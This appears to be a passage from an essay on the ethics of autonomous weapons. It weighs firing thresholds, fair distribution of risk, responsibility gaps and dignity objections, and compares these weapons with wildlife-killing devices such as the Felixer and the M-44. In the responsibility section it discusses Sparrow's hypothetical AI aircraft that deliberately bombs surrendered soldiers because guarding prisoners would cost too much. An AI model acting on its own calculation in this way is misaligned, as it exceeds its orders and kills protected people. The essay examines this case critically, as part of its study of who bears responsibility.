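Suppose that killing a civilian does harm worth 99B. If a missed target does no harm, the threshold for firing is 0.99. If a missed enemy does harm worth 100B, the threshold falls to just under 0.5, even though the harm assigned to killing a civilian hasn't changed. The rule then permits firing at someone who is as likely to be a civilian as a fighter. In war, therefore, the harm that missed enemies can do lowers the threshold in the same situations where the harm to civilians is a reason to keep it high.

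How far the threshold for firing should fall depends partly on whom a missed enemy can hurt. If a ship's gun misses an incoming missile, the crew may die, whereas an enemy who escapes an unmanned drone may be able to destroy only the drone. An army that sends machines in place of soldiers can therefore set a higher threshold. It loses this advantage if it sets the machine to fire in self-defense as readily as a soldier would.

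### Is a civilian's life a cost?

At a threshold of 0.99, the rule would approve 100 strikes that each had a 1 per cent chance of killing a civilian, even though one civilian would probably die. That civilian could object that they had done nothing to lose their right not to be attacked, and that the deaths of 99 fighters do not make up for theirs. Raising C to 999B makes such deaths rarer, but the rule still treats a civilian's death as justified if enough fighters are killed.

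The usual reply is that every permitted weapon imposes some risk on civilians. Artillery shells go astray, and soldiers mistake farmers for fighters. If no risk were acceptable, the threshold would be 1, and no soldier or machine could ever fire. Some risk must therefore be permissible if any war is, but this argument doesn't establish how much, or that adding up harms and benefits is the right way to decide.

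Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, try to set a limit without adding up lives in this way. They start from a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability a system ought to have. For example, an engineer might have to design a bridge to last 100 years, carry five-ton vehicles and survive a moderate earthquake. The right level depends on the bridge's value, the cost of making it safer and who would be hurt if it fell. For a weapon, they think the crucial question is whether it distributes risk fairly.

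They illustrate fairness with policies for protecting 20 million people. The philosopher James Lenman devised policies E and F, and Simpson and Müller added G:

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
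| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but does so by making a million people five times less safe than if nobody had acted. Those people could reasonably refuse it. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons could resemble G, because the army that uses them takes its own soldiers out of danger and civilians on the other side face less risk than they would from human troops.

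Their proposal therefore requires the risk to those civilians to be lower than it would be with an all-human force, and as low as is technologically feasible. Simpson and Müller accept that an army may not increase the danger to enemy civilians to protect its own soldiers. On their view, M cannot justify lowering the threshold so far that civilians would have been safer with human troops.

This is a better standard than a single ratio for weighing civilians against fighters, because it depends on whether each person at risk could accept the policy. But the first condition requires the same missing data as Arkin's comparison with soldiers, so nobody can yet show that any autonomous weapon meets it.

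Simpson and Müller also treat the enemy's civilians as one group, but an average can hide a policy like F, just as it can hide a Felixer's errors with Tasmanian devils. They suggest using a weapon to target Islamic State's armed pick-up trucks in Syria. Such a weapon might make most civilians safer while endangering those who drive pick-ups. By Simpson and Müller's own reasoning, those drivers would have good grounds to reject its use, so the test should apply separately to each group that the weapon might confuse with its targets.

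An autonomous weapon that lowers the risk to civilians in each operation may not lower it overall. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that such weapons might make governments more willing to go to war. If a weapon cut the risk per operation by 40 per cent but led an army to carry out twice as many operations, the total risk would rise by 20 per cent.

### Can anyone justly take the blame?

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that some weapons would be wrong to use because nobody could justly take the blame for what they did. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers who could be responsible:

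- **The programmers** may have warned the buyers that the machine could attack the wrong people. They also cannot predict or control what it does once it learns from experience, much as parents cannot control children who have left home.
- **The commander** ordered the mission but did not choose the target. The more the machine really makes its own choices, the less fair it is to punish the commander for them.
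- **The machine** could be responsible only if people could punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires real suffering. A machine that could suffer in the right way would be a moral person, so sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

Sparrow argues that an army can fight justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He considers this the least that an army owes the people it kills, and he thinks their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. In his view, using a weapon is wrong if nobody can justly be held responsible for its killings.

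Sparrow does not extend the argument to existing autonomous weapons. He accepts that they are like long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot takes on the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. A Felixer that mistakes a devil for a cat, or a drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank, has not chosen its own goals, so the people who chose the device, its settings and its location can still be responsible for the error.

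Simpson and Müller deny that even machines with more independence would create a responsibility gap. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who can make choices but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. Simpson and Müller reply that this does not excuse the adults. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, is responsible for killings by the children his force abducted and armed. Likewise, someone who gives a learner driver the car keys and lets them drive alone is negligent.

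This is convincing when the people in charge could see the danger, but less so for a junior officer whose superiors approved the weapon and said it was safe. In that case, those who tested and approved it should take the blame instead, as Simpson and Müller allow, though an army may find it easier to punish the officer.

Simpson and Müller do accept a different gap. Even if a weapon were as reliable as morality requires, and its makers, regulators and users had all done their duty, it would still kill some civilians by mistake, perhaps one for every 100 fighters it attacks. Those killings would override the victims' rights, but nobody would be to blame for them, just as nobody is if a sound bridge collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years.

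Someone who is not to blame for a harm may still owe compensation for it. Simpson and Müller's example is the malaria drug Mefloquine, which causes hallucinations in some patients. Its maker may be right to sell it and still owe those patients compensation. They add that one patient's hallucinations cannot show whether the drug is safe enough, because that depends on how many other people took it and what happened to them. Likewise, one civilian death cannot show whether a weapon is reliable enough. An army that calls a death an unavoidable error is asking outsiders to trust counts of the weapon's uses and outcomes that it has not published.

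### Tracing a mistake to a person

The records for Felixers are good enough to separate many human mistakes from mechanical ones. Each machine takes photographs and logs the time, the animal's speed and angle, and the sensors the animal triggered. Staff upload these records to an online database. The records let Pedler and colleagues trace the shot at the bilby to a particular machine and setting.

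Permits identify the people involved. Under the New South Wales Environment Protection Authority's *Pesticide Control (1080 Felixer Cartridge) Order 2022*, a qualified officer must assess both the user and the site before handing over any cartridges. The user needs the landholder's written consent and a certificate from the manufacturer's training course, and must record every site. Landholders within a kilometre must receive at least 72 hours' notice, with contact details and a warning about pets, and a new notice every six months. The maximum penalty for breaking the order is A$60,000 for an individual and A$120,000 for a corporation.

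The rules for the earlier trials were stricter in some ways. NSW EPA's *Pesticide Control (1080 Felixer Cartridge Trial) Order 2020* (2020) required users to report any non-target animal that a cartridge killed, though this duty has limited value if nobody finds the animal. Users had to check each machine at least every two months, or every four in remote areas without vehicle access, and keep it at least 150 metres from any dwelling. They also had to sign an indemnity form, presumably so that the agency supplying the poison would not have to pay for users' mistakes. The 2022 order has none of these clauses, although the product label or the officer's risk assessment may impose similar conditions.

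Military investigators often lack such records, and they may find no one who is criminally liable. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits autonomous weapons poorly because a machine cannot commit a crime. Prosecutors would generally have to show that the commander's own decision to use the weapon was criminal. That usually requires intent or something close to it, so a commander who was merely careless may escape conviction.

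A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation, where the case demands it, if it has broken the rules. But a mistaken killing that happens despite every feasible precaution may break no rule, and the victim's family may then have no legal claim. Simpson and Müller think nobody is to blame for much the same deaths. The United States has sometimes made voluntary payments to civilians in such cases without accepting liability. A state that wants to use autonomous weapons could promise compensation for every civilian they kill by mistake, even if nobody was at fault.

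### The M-44 and the Idaho case

The M-44 is much simpler than the Felixer, and it has injured people. Wildlife Services, a programme of the US Department of Agriculture, uses it mainly to kill coyotes. It looks like a lawn sprinkler. Staff set it in the ground and smear it with bait, and when an animal pulls on it, a spring releases a spray of sodium cyanide. It has no classifier, so its selectivity depends on the bait, the site and which animals pull hard enough.

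Official counts nevertheless suggest that few of the animals it kills are non-targets:

| Period | Animals killed | Non-targets | Share of kills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1986 | 103,255 | 4,868 | 4.7% |
| 2014–2022 | About 90,000 | Over 2,000 | About 2% |
| 2024 | 4,664 | 47 | 1.0% |

The figures are government data reported by campaigners and journalists. The Animal Welfare Institute (2019) reported the oldest, Fortune (2023) those for 2014 to 2022, and Predator Defense's *2024 USDA Wildlife Services M-44 Kills* the latest. In 2025 the devices killed only 202 animals, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *“Cyanide Bombs” Killed Dramatically Less Wildlife in 2025, Data Shows* (2026).

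The M-44 figures can't be compared directly with those for the Felixers in Sturt. The M-44 figures, which make it look more selective, count deaths, while the Sturt figures count shots, 3.6 per cent of which were at non-targets. Those shots probably killed few animals, if any. Wildlife Services also has no photographs of the animals that sniffed an M-44 and walked away, so nobody can calculate the device's false-positive rate.

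The non-target counts also depend on what the agency meant to kill. USDA Wildlife Services' *The Use of Sodium Cyanide in Wildlife Damage Management* (2019) lists red and grey foxes among the M-44's targets, yet 31 of the 47 non-targets in 2024 appear to have been foxes, presumably killed by devices set for coyotes. M-44s also killed at least 1,182 dogs between 2000 and 2016, but wild dogs are another intended target, so it is unclear from the total how many were pets.

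None of these counts includes people. On 16 March 2017, 14-year-old Canyon Mansfield was walking his Labrador on a hill behind his home in Pocatello, Idaho, when he noticed what looked like a small pipe. East Idaho News' *Father of cyanide victim* reported that it was an M-44, which sprayed cyanide in his face. He was injured, and the dog died. According to KTVB, the Department of Agriculture had placed the device the month before, on public land about 122 metres from the house. A Felixer could not have been placed at that distance under the 150-metre rule in the New South Wales trials.

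The family sued, and in 2020 the federal government admitted negligence and agreed to pay $38,500. KIFI's *U.S. government agrees to pay Pocatello family $38,500 over M-44 bomb* reports that $30,000 was for the boy's physical and emotional distress and $8,500 was for the dog. The government paid, as is usual under US law when a federal employee is negligent at work.

Nobody had chosen the boy or the dog as a target. Sparrow says similarly that nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies from an anti-personnel mine. But someone had chosen to put cyanide near a house, and that was enough to establish fault without a log or a photograph. It helped that the victim survived to describe what happened, and that only one agency could have put the device there. A family whose house is hit by an unmarked drone may have neither advantage.

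The payment came to about 43 cents for each animal that M-44s killed between 2014 and 2022, which gave the agency little financial reason to change. Wildlife Services had removed all its M-44s from Idaho long before the settlement. In 2023 the Bureau of Land Management banned the devices on the land it manages, which is much of the country's public land. The bureau agreed in April 2026 to allow them again case by case, according to a letter from Predator Defense (2026) urging the government to reconsider.

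## Would an accurate machine still wrong the people it kills?

Many critics think an autonomous weapon would wrong the soldiers it killed even if it never hit anyone else. They disagree about why, and most of their reasons apply equally to missiles and artillery. The strongest reason is that the law allows soldiers to kill but does not require them to, so a soldier can choose to spare someone, while a machine built to kill whenever the law allows would not.

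### Heyns on death by algorithm

In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, the human rights lawyer Heyns asks whether machines can pick lawful targets, and then whether they should be the ones to pick them. The second question applies even to enemy soldiers, whom an army may lawfully kill.

Heyns thinks autonomous weapons should not kill people even if they are accurate, partly because the right to life forbids arbitrary killing. Following the philosopher Peter Asaro, he argues that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether force is necessary in that case. Someone who programs or activates an autonomous weapon decides in advance, about people they may never have seen and a situation they can only guess at. Heyns compares this to a mandatory death sentence, in which a legislature condemns a whole category of offenders before a judge has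 heard any of their cases. He also compares it to a German law that would have let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down that law in 2006, partly because it violated the dignity of the people on board.

His other reason is the dignity of the victim. Heyns holds that people must treat one another as separate and irreplaceable individuals, and that a machine which reduces a soldier to data treats him as an object to destroy. Ariadna Pop, a Swiss diplomat, quotes him on the ICRC's blog as saying that death by algorithm treats people like "pests or objects". The victim also loses any hope of mercy. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler could have shot down a damaged American bomber but escorted it to safety instead. An autonomous fighter programmed to attack enemy bombers would have shot it down.

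The demand for individual treatment is hard to reconcile with the law of war, which, as Heyns notes, lets commanders attack people by category. A crew that bombs a barracks knows nothing about the men asleep inside. Heyns asks only that someone has considered whether the attack is necessary, not whether each shot is. But a commander who launches an autonomous weapon at a road where only tanks are in sight has also considered whether the attack is necessary. The objection is much stronger against a weapon that searches a wide area for hours.

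Heyns accepts some weapons that arguably fit the usual definition of autonomy. One of his examples is a weapon that could enter a building full of civilians and attack only a commander whom a person had already identified. His test is whether people keep "meaningful human control". He can imagine people meeting that test just by programming the machine, as long as they have a real chance to override it.

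The hardest case for Heyns is a fully autonomous weapon that would save lives by making fewer mistakes than soldiers, but he would still forbid it. He points out that human rights law also forbids torture, even where torture might save lives. The comparison works only if being killed by a machine is a wrong comparable to torture, which is the point in dispute. A targeted soldier may die whichever weapon the army uses, but a civilian may survive only if it uses the more accurate one. That civilian might reasonably ask why the manner of the soldier's death should matter more than the civilian's survival.

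### Sparrow on respect for the enemy

Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion from the ethics of war. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's essay *War and Massacre* (1972), and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whatever we do to people intentionally, we must aim it at them as subjects, in a way that they could recognise.
2. This holds even in war. A soldier who considers whether someone is a civilian grants that the person may have a right not to be attacked, and so acknowledges their humanity.
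3. When an autonomous weapon decides to attack, nobody stands in that relationship to the person it kills.
4. The attack therefore fails to respect its victim, however accurate the machine is.

Step 3 treats the robot itself as the killer, and Sparrow admits that the strongest form of the argument depends on this. If the robot is only a tool, the relationship that matters is between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. The officer does not know who those people will be, but the same is true of an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away, or who lays a mine that kills whoever treads on it. If a relationship of respect is possible when using those weapons, it seems possible when using an autonomous one.

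Sparrow does not fully concede the point. He says that the more advocates praise these weapons for making complex decisions alone, the harder it is to believe that the weapons merely carry out an officer's intentions. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, doubt that this helps his argument. They suggest that a machine could come between the officer and the victim only if it were a full moral agent, in which case the machine itself could respect the victim.

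Sparrow therefore falls back on the claim that respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, but most people think it wrong because of the contempt it expresses. What counts as mutilation varies between societies and over time. Sparrow takes a 2013 survey of Americans, which found strong hostility to autonomous weapons, as evidence that most people think sending a robot to kill someone treats that person "like vermin". This version of the argument works even if the robot is a tool. It also explains how firing a missile from a helicopter could be acceptable when firing the same missile from an autonomous aircraft is not.

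This objection rests on convention, so it would lapse if the convention changed. Sparrow concedes that this will eventually happen if armies adopt these weapons and the public gets used to them, as it did to artillery and submarines, but he suspects that outrage is more likely to grow. The survey is also weak evidence about an error-free machine. People may dislike killer robots because they expect robots to make mistakes, and they might answer differently about a robot that never made any.

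### Is dignity too vague?

Human Rights Watch describes dignity as a universal and inviolable inherent worth, and says that autonomous weapons would violate it because of how they make decisions. Rosert and Sauer want campaigners to emphasize dignity over the danger to civilians. Pop complains that such arguments rarely explain how the weapons violate dignity, and considers two meanings of the word.

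If dignity comes from people's ability to make their own choices, killing them against their will conflicts with it, whether the weapon is autonomous, a rifle or a remotely piloted drone. If dignity is a high rank that all humans share, one could argue that being killed by something of lower rank degrades people. Pop replies that a fatal virus would then violate its victim's dignity, which seems absurd. She suspects that the idea amounts to speciesism, a preference for our own species held without argument.

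The virus is an imperfect counterexample because usually nobody sends it. A guard who sets dogs on a prisoner degrades him in a way that a stray dog's attack would not. A defender of the dignity argument could say that the insult comes from the people who send the machine. That reply leads back to Sparrow's comparison with mines and missiles, which people also send.

In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Sharkey (2019) accepts that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several senses, but does not accept that they are unique in this. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whose criticisms Sharkey reviews, thinks the weapons threaten civilians' dignity mainly through dread, because living under unpredictable machines could cause mental suffering as serious as some torture. But remotely controlled drones can cause the same dread, and chemical and nuclear weapons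 also cause extreme suffering.

Sharkey gives an example of how vague the word "dignity" can be. After scientists threatened to boycott the South Korean university KAIST over its work on military AI, its president promised that it would do no research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Sharkey notes that nobody could tell from this what else, if anything, the university had ruled out. It could have been all military research.

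Sharkey still wants a ban, mainly because she thinks machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants and lack the moral understanding that the law of war requires. The first reason would not apply to a machine that makes no mistakes.

### A contract between soldiers

Skerker and colleagues look for an objection that applies to autonomous weapons but not to missiles. They think of soldiers on opposing sides as parties to a contract, in which each gives up the right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers and gains permission to attack them. But people can give up this right only to someone capable of having duties, which requires understanding what a human life is worth. A machine that cannot fear death and has no plans of its own lacks this understanding. Soldiers have therefore not given it permission to kill them, and an officer cannot transfer his own permission to it, just as a client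 who lets an accountant see her financial records has not agreed to let the accountant send them to another firm.

An ordinary missile doesn't raise this problem, even at long range, because a person chooses its target. Skerker and colleagues add that an army would wrong its enemies in the same way if it sent trained dogs or children to kill them.

One reply to the theory is that every weapon is only a tool. Skerker and colleagues accept this reply for simple autonomous weapons and limit their objection to highly sophisticated ones, which follow the rules of war at least as well as soldiers do. Their objection would therefore not apply to a drone with a crude tank recogniser, which is awkward because that drone is more dangerous to civilians than the weapons they object to.

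The contract also fits volunteers better than conscripts, whom Skerker and colleagues set aside, and many of the soldiers now fighting in Ukraine did not volunteer. The three authors present the theory mainly to explain why so many people find killer robots grotesque. One of them admits to finding it no worse to be killed by a robot than by a terrorist.

### The freedom not to shoot

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not feel like shooting at him and held his fire, though the law would have allowed the shot. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) base their argument in *Programmed to Obey* on this story, which they take from the philosopher Michael Walzer.

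Shany and Shereshevsky assume, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons obey the law better than people do, and oppose them anyway. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them, so a machine that attacks every lawful target it finds removes a choice the law left open. They think the choice itself matters more than any kindness behind it. A soldier might hold fire out of pity or on a whim, and as long as that is possible, the person targeted can hope for it.

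Error rates do not capture this kind of restraint, and an accuracy test would count Orwell's decision as a miss. Suppose soldiers in a battle could lawfully kill 100 enemies. They spare five, kill the other 95, and kill three civilians by mistake. A machine in the same battle kills all 100 enemies and one civilian. On that test, the machine makes fewer errors of both kinds, misses and mistaken killings, but it kills three more people than the soldiers do. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how often soldiers spare people they could lawfully kill.

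The comparison to artillery is a weaker objection to this argument than to the others. A gun crew firing at a map reference will never see a man holding up his trousers, but someone can still decide against that particular barrage. When an autonomous weapon finds its targets hours after launch, nobody can decide against that particular attack.

Shany and Shereshevsky go too far when they say that the machine predetermines the outcome. If a weapon missed as many of its targets as a Felixer does, the people it targeted would have a good chance of surviving. They would lack only the hope that someone might decide to spare them. It is hard to say whether a frightened soldier would care about losing that hope.

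A soldier who is free to hold fire is also free to shoot a prisoner. Shany and Shereshevsky raise this problem for arguments based on compassion, since soldiers also feel anger and cruelty, but it partly applies to their own argument from choice. They would have to show that the freedom to show mercy is worth the crimes that come with it, or propose keeping the human in control while a machine blocks unlawful shots. The second option seems more promising, at least where there is a working radio link.

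Shany and Shereshevsky also acknowledge that other considerations could outweigh the argument, particularly if machines greatly reduced the harm done in war. The argument would also weaken if engineers built machines that sometimes held fire when the law let them shoot, although they see few signs that states plan to do this. Such machines would spare people because they were programmed to, so Shany and Shereshevsky are unsure how far this would restore the choice they want to protect.

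### Does the comparison with pests hold?

Heyns says that the machines treat people like pests, and Sparrow says that they treat people like vermin. Both seem to assume that people may kill pests in this way. A traditional Kantian view supports that assumption, because it holds that humans have dignity because they can govern themselves by moral principles. Since cats cannot do this, a machine that kills one disrespects nobody.

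The philosopher Tom Regan rejected this view in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). He argued that any animal with beliefs, desires, memories and a welfare of its own is the "subject of a life" and has the same inherent value as a person. Cats clearly qualify, and starfish probably do not. Regan also denied that people may sacrifice individual animals for the good of a species. On his theory, using a Felixer wrongs the cats it kills, even if it saves the last bilbies in a reserve. A cat that kills a bilby does not wrong it, because on Regan's theory cats have no duties.

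In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Christine Korsgaard uses Kant's own philosophy to argue for a related conclusion. She says that when people pursue what is good for them and expect others to respect it, they treat it as important simply because it is good for a creature whose life can go well or badly. Other animals are also such creatures, so she concludes that, to be consistent, people must treat them as ends in themselves, even though animals cannot make moral laws or have duties.

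If either philosopher is right, critics of autonomous weapons can no longer argue that machines may kill pests but not people on the grounds that people are not pests. They can still object that the machine wrongly treats a soldier's life as if it did not matter, and the same objection would apply to a machine that kills the cat.

It is also possible to think that cats have moral claims and that killing them is justified to protect the animals they hunt. Many people think about enemy soldiers in much this way. A land manager who took this view would still have to choose the least cruel method that works. Whether a machine is worse for the cat than a shooter depends on which objection to the machine one accepts:

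| Objection | Does it apply to a cat? |
|---|---|
| Heyns: nobody considered the individual | Possibly, if each cat is irreplaceable, as Regan's theory suggests |
| Sparrow: the victim should be able to recognise the attack as aimed at a subject | No way of killing a cat could meet this standard, including shooting |
| Skerker and colleagues: soldiers gave up their right only to beings with duties | Cats never gave up a right to anyone, so a shooter has no more permission than a machine |
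| Shany and Shereshevsky: someone should be free to hold fire | Partly, since a shooter can spare a cat, but the cat cannot hope for it |

Poison bait does no better than the Felixer in any of these rows. The person who lays the bait has not considered the individual cat and cannot choose to spare one that comes to eat.

One reason to think that the manner of the decision cannot wrong a cat is that respect for the dead depends on shared understandings of how people should treat one another, and cats take no part in these. This is a better reason than the cat's ignorance of the decision, because a corpse does not know about its mutilation either, and Sparrow counts that as a wrong.

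How it dies clearly matters to the cat. Felixers and many cat baits use the same poison, 1080, which takes hours to kill and can cause seizures. A good shot kills at once, though a bad one leaves the cat wounded. A shooter might also notice that a cat is nursing and look for her kittens. A Felixer would fire at the mother and probably ignore the kittens, which might then starve. Human judgement can therefore be better for an animal because of its results, not because it shows more respect.

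### Poisons that passed between pest control and war

Kant thought that people who are cruel to animals become hard toward other people. A modern version of this worry is that killing animals by machine will make it easier to kill people by machine, either because armies reuse the technology or because the public gets used to the idea. Some writers on COTSbot assumed that armies would reuse the technology.

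Techniques and attitudes have passed between pest control and war before. The historian Edmund Russell describes the exchange in *War and Nature* (2001), a study of insecticides and chemical weapons. Armies in the First World War used chloropicrin as a poison gas. American scientists tested it on body lice, and after the war it became a fumigant for pests in grain and soil. In 1936 the German chemist Gerhard Schrader discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, while looking for new insecticides. Related compounds became common insecticides after 1945. During the Second World War American aircraft, some using tanks designed for smoke and poison gas, sprayed the insecticide DDT over Pacific islands.

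The Felixer's poison, 1080, has a similar past. During the Second World War, British chemists studied close relatives of 1080 as possible weapons, while American researchers, who could no longer import enough rat poison, found that 1080 killed rodents.

War and pest control also borrowed language from each other. In 1944 William Porter, the head of the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, said that poisoning Japanese people, insects and rats involved essentially the same biological principles. In 1945 a US Marine magazine printed a cartoon of the Japanese as a species of louse and described the Marines' task as extermination. In Germany, Heinrich Himmler compared antisemitism to delousing, and the SS murdered about a million people at Auschwitz, most of them with Zyklon B, a commercial pesticide.

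This history shows that knowledge, equipment and slogans can pass easily between pest control and warfare when the same chemists, companies and officers work on both. It is much weaker evidence that killing insects made people more willing to kill each other. The United States poisoned insects throughout the war but never used poison gas against Japan, and Germany made thousands of tonnes of tabun but did not use it in battle. Hatred of the Japanese and of Jews had other sources, and propagandists may have borrowed the language of pest control because the hatred was already there.

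A human decision also does not guarantee respect. SS doctors looked at many of the new arrivals at Auschwitz and chose who would die at once, yet they treated their victims as vermin. Heyns and Sparrow could reply that a human decision is necessary for respect but not sufficient, and this history does not refute that claim.

Nerve agents and the insecticides related to them block the same enzyme in insects and people, so a chemist who finds one may have found the other. Sensors and classifiers are harder to adapt for war, because software that recognises cats cannot recognise soldiers. An army could reuse only the more general parts, such as the cameras, chips, training methods, and experience of keeping such machines working in mud and dust. Armies can get most of this elsewhere, as Russia did for the drones in Zaporizhzhia.

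Attitudes toward wildlife control devices could carry over to autonomous weapons even if the two share no parts. If Sparrow is right that the objection to killer robots rests on convention, familiarity with machines that kill animals could weaken it. There seems to be no published survey of whether rangers who work with Felixers object less to autonomous weapons than other people do. Familiarity can also increase opposition. The M-44 gained many opponents after the Idaho case, and in *Silent Spring* (1962) Rachel Carson turned people against insecticides partly by comparing them to nuclear fallout.
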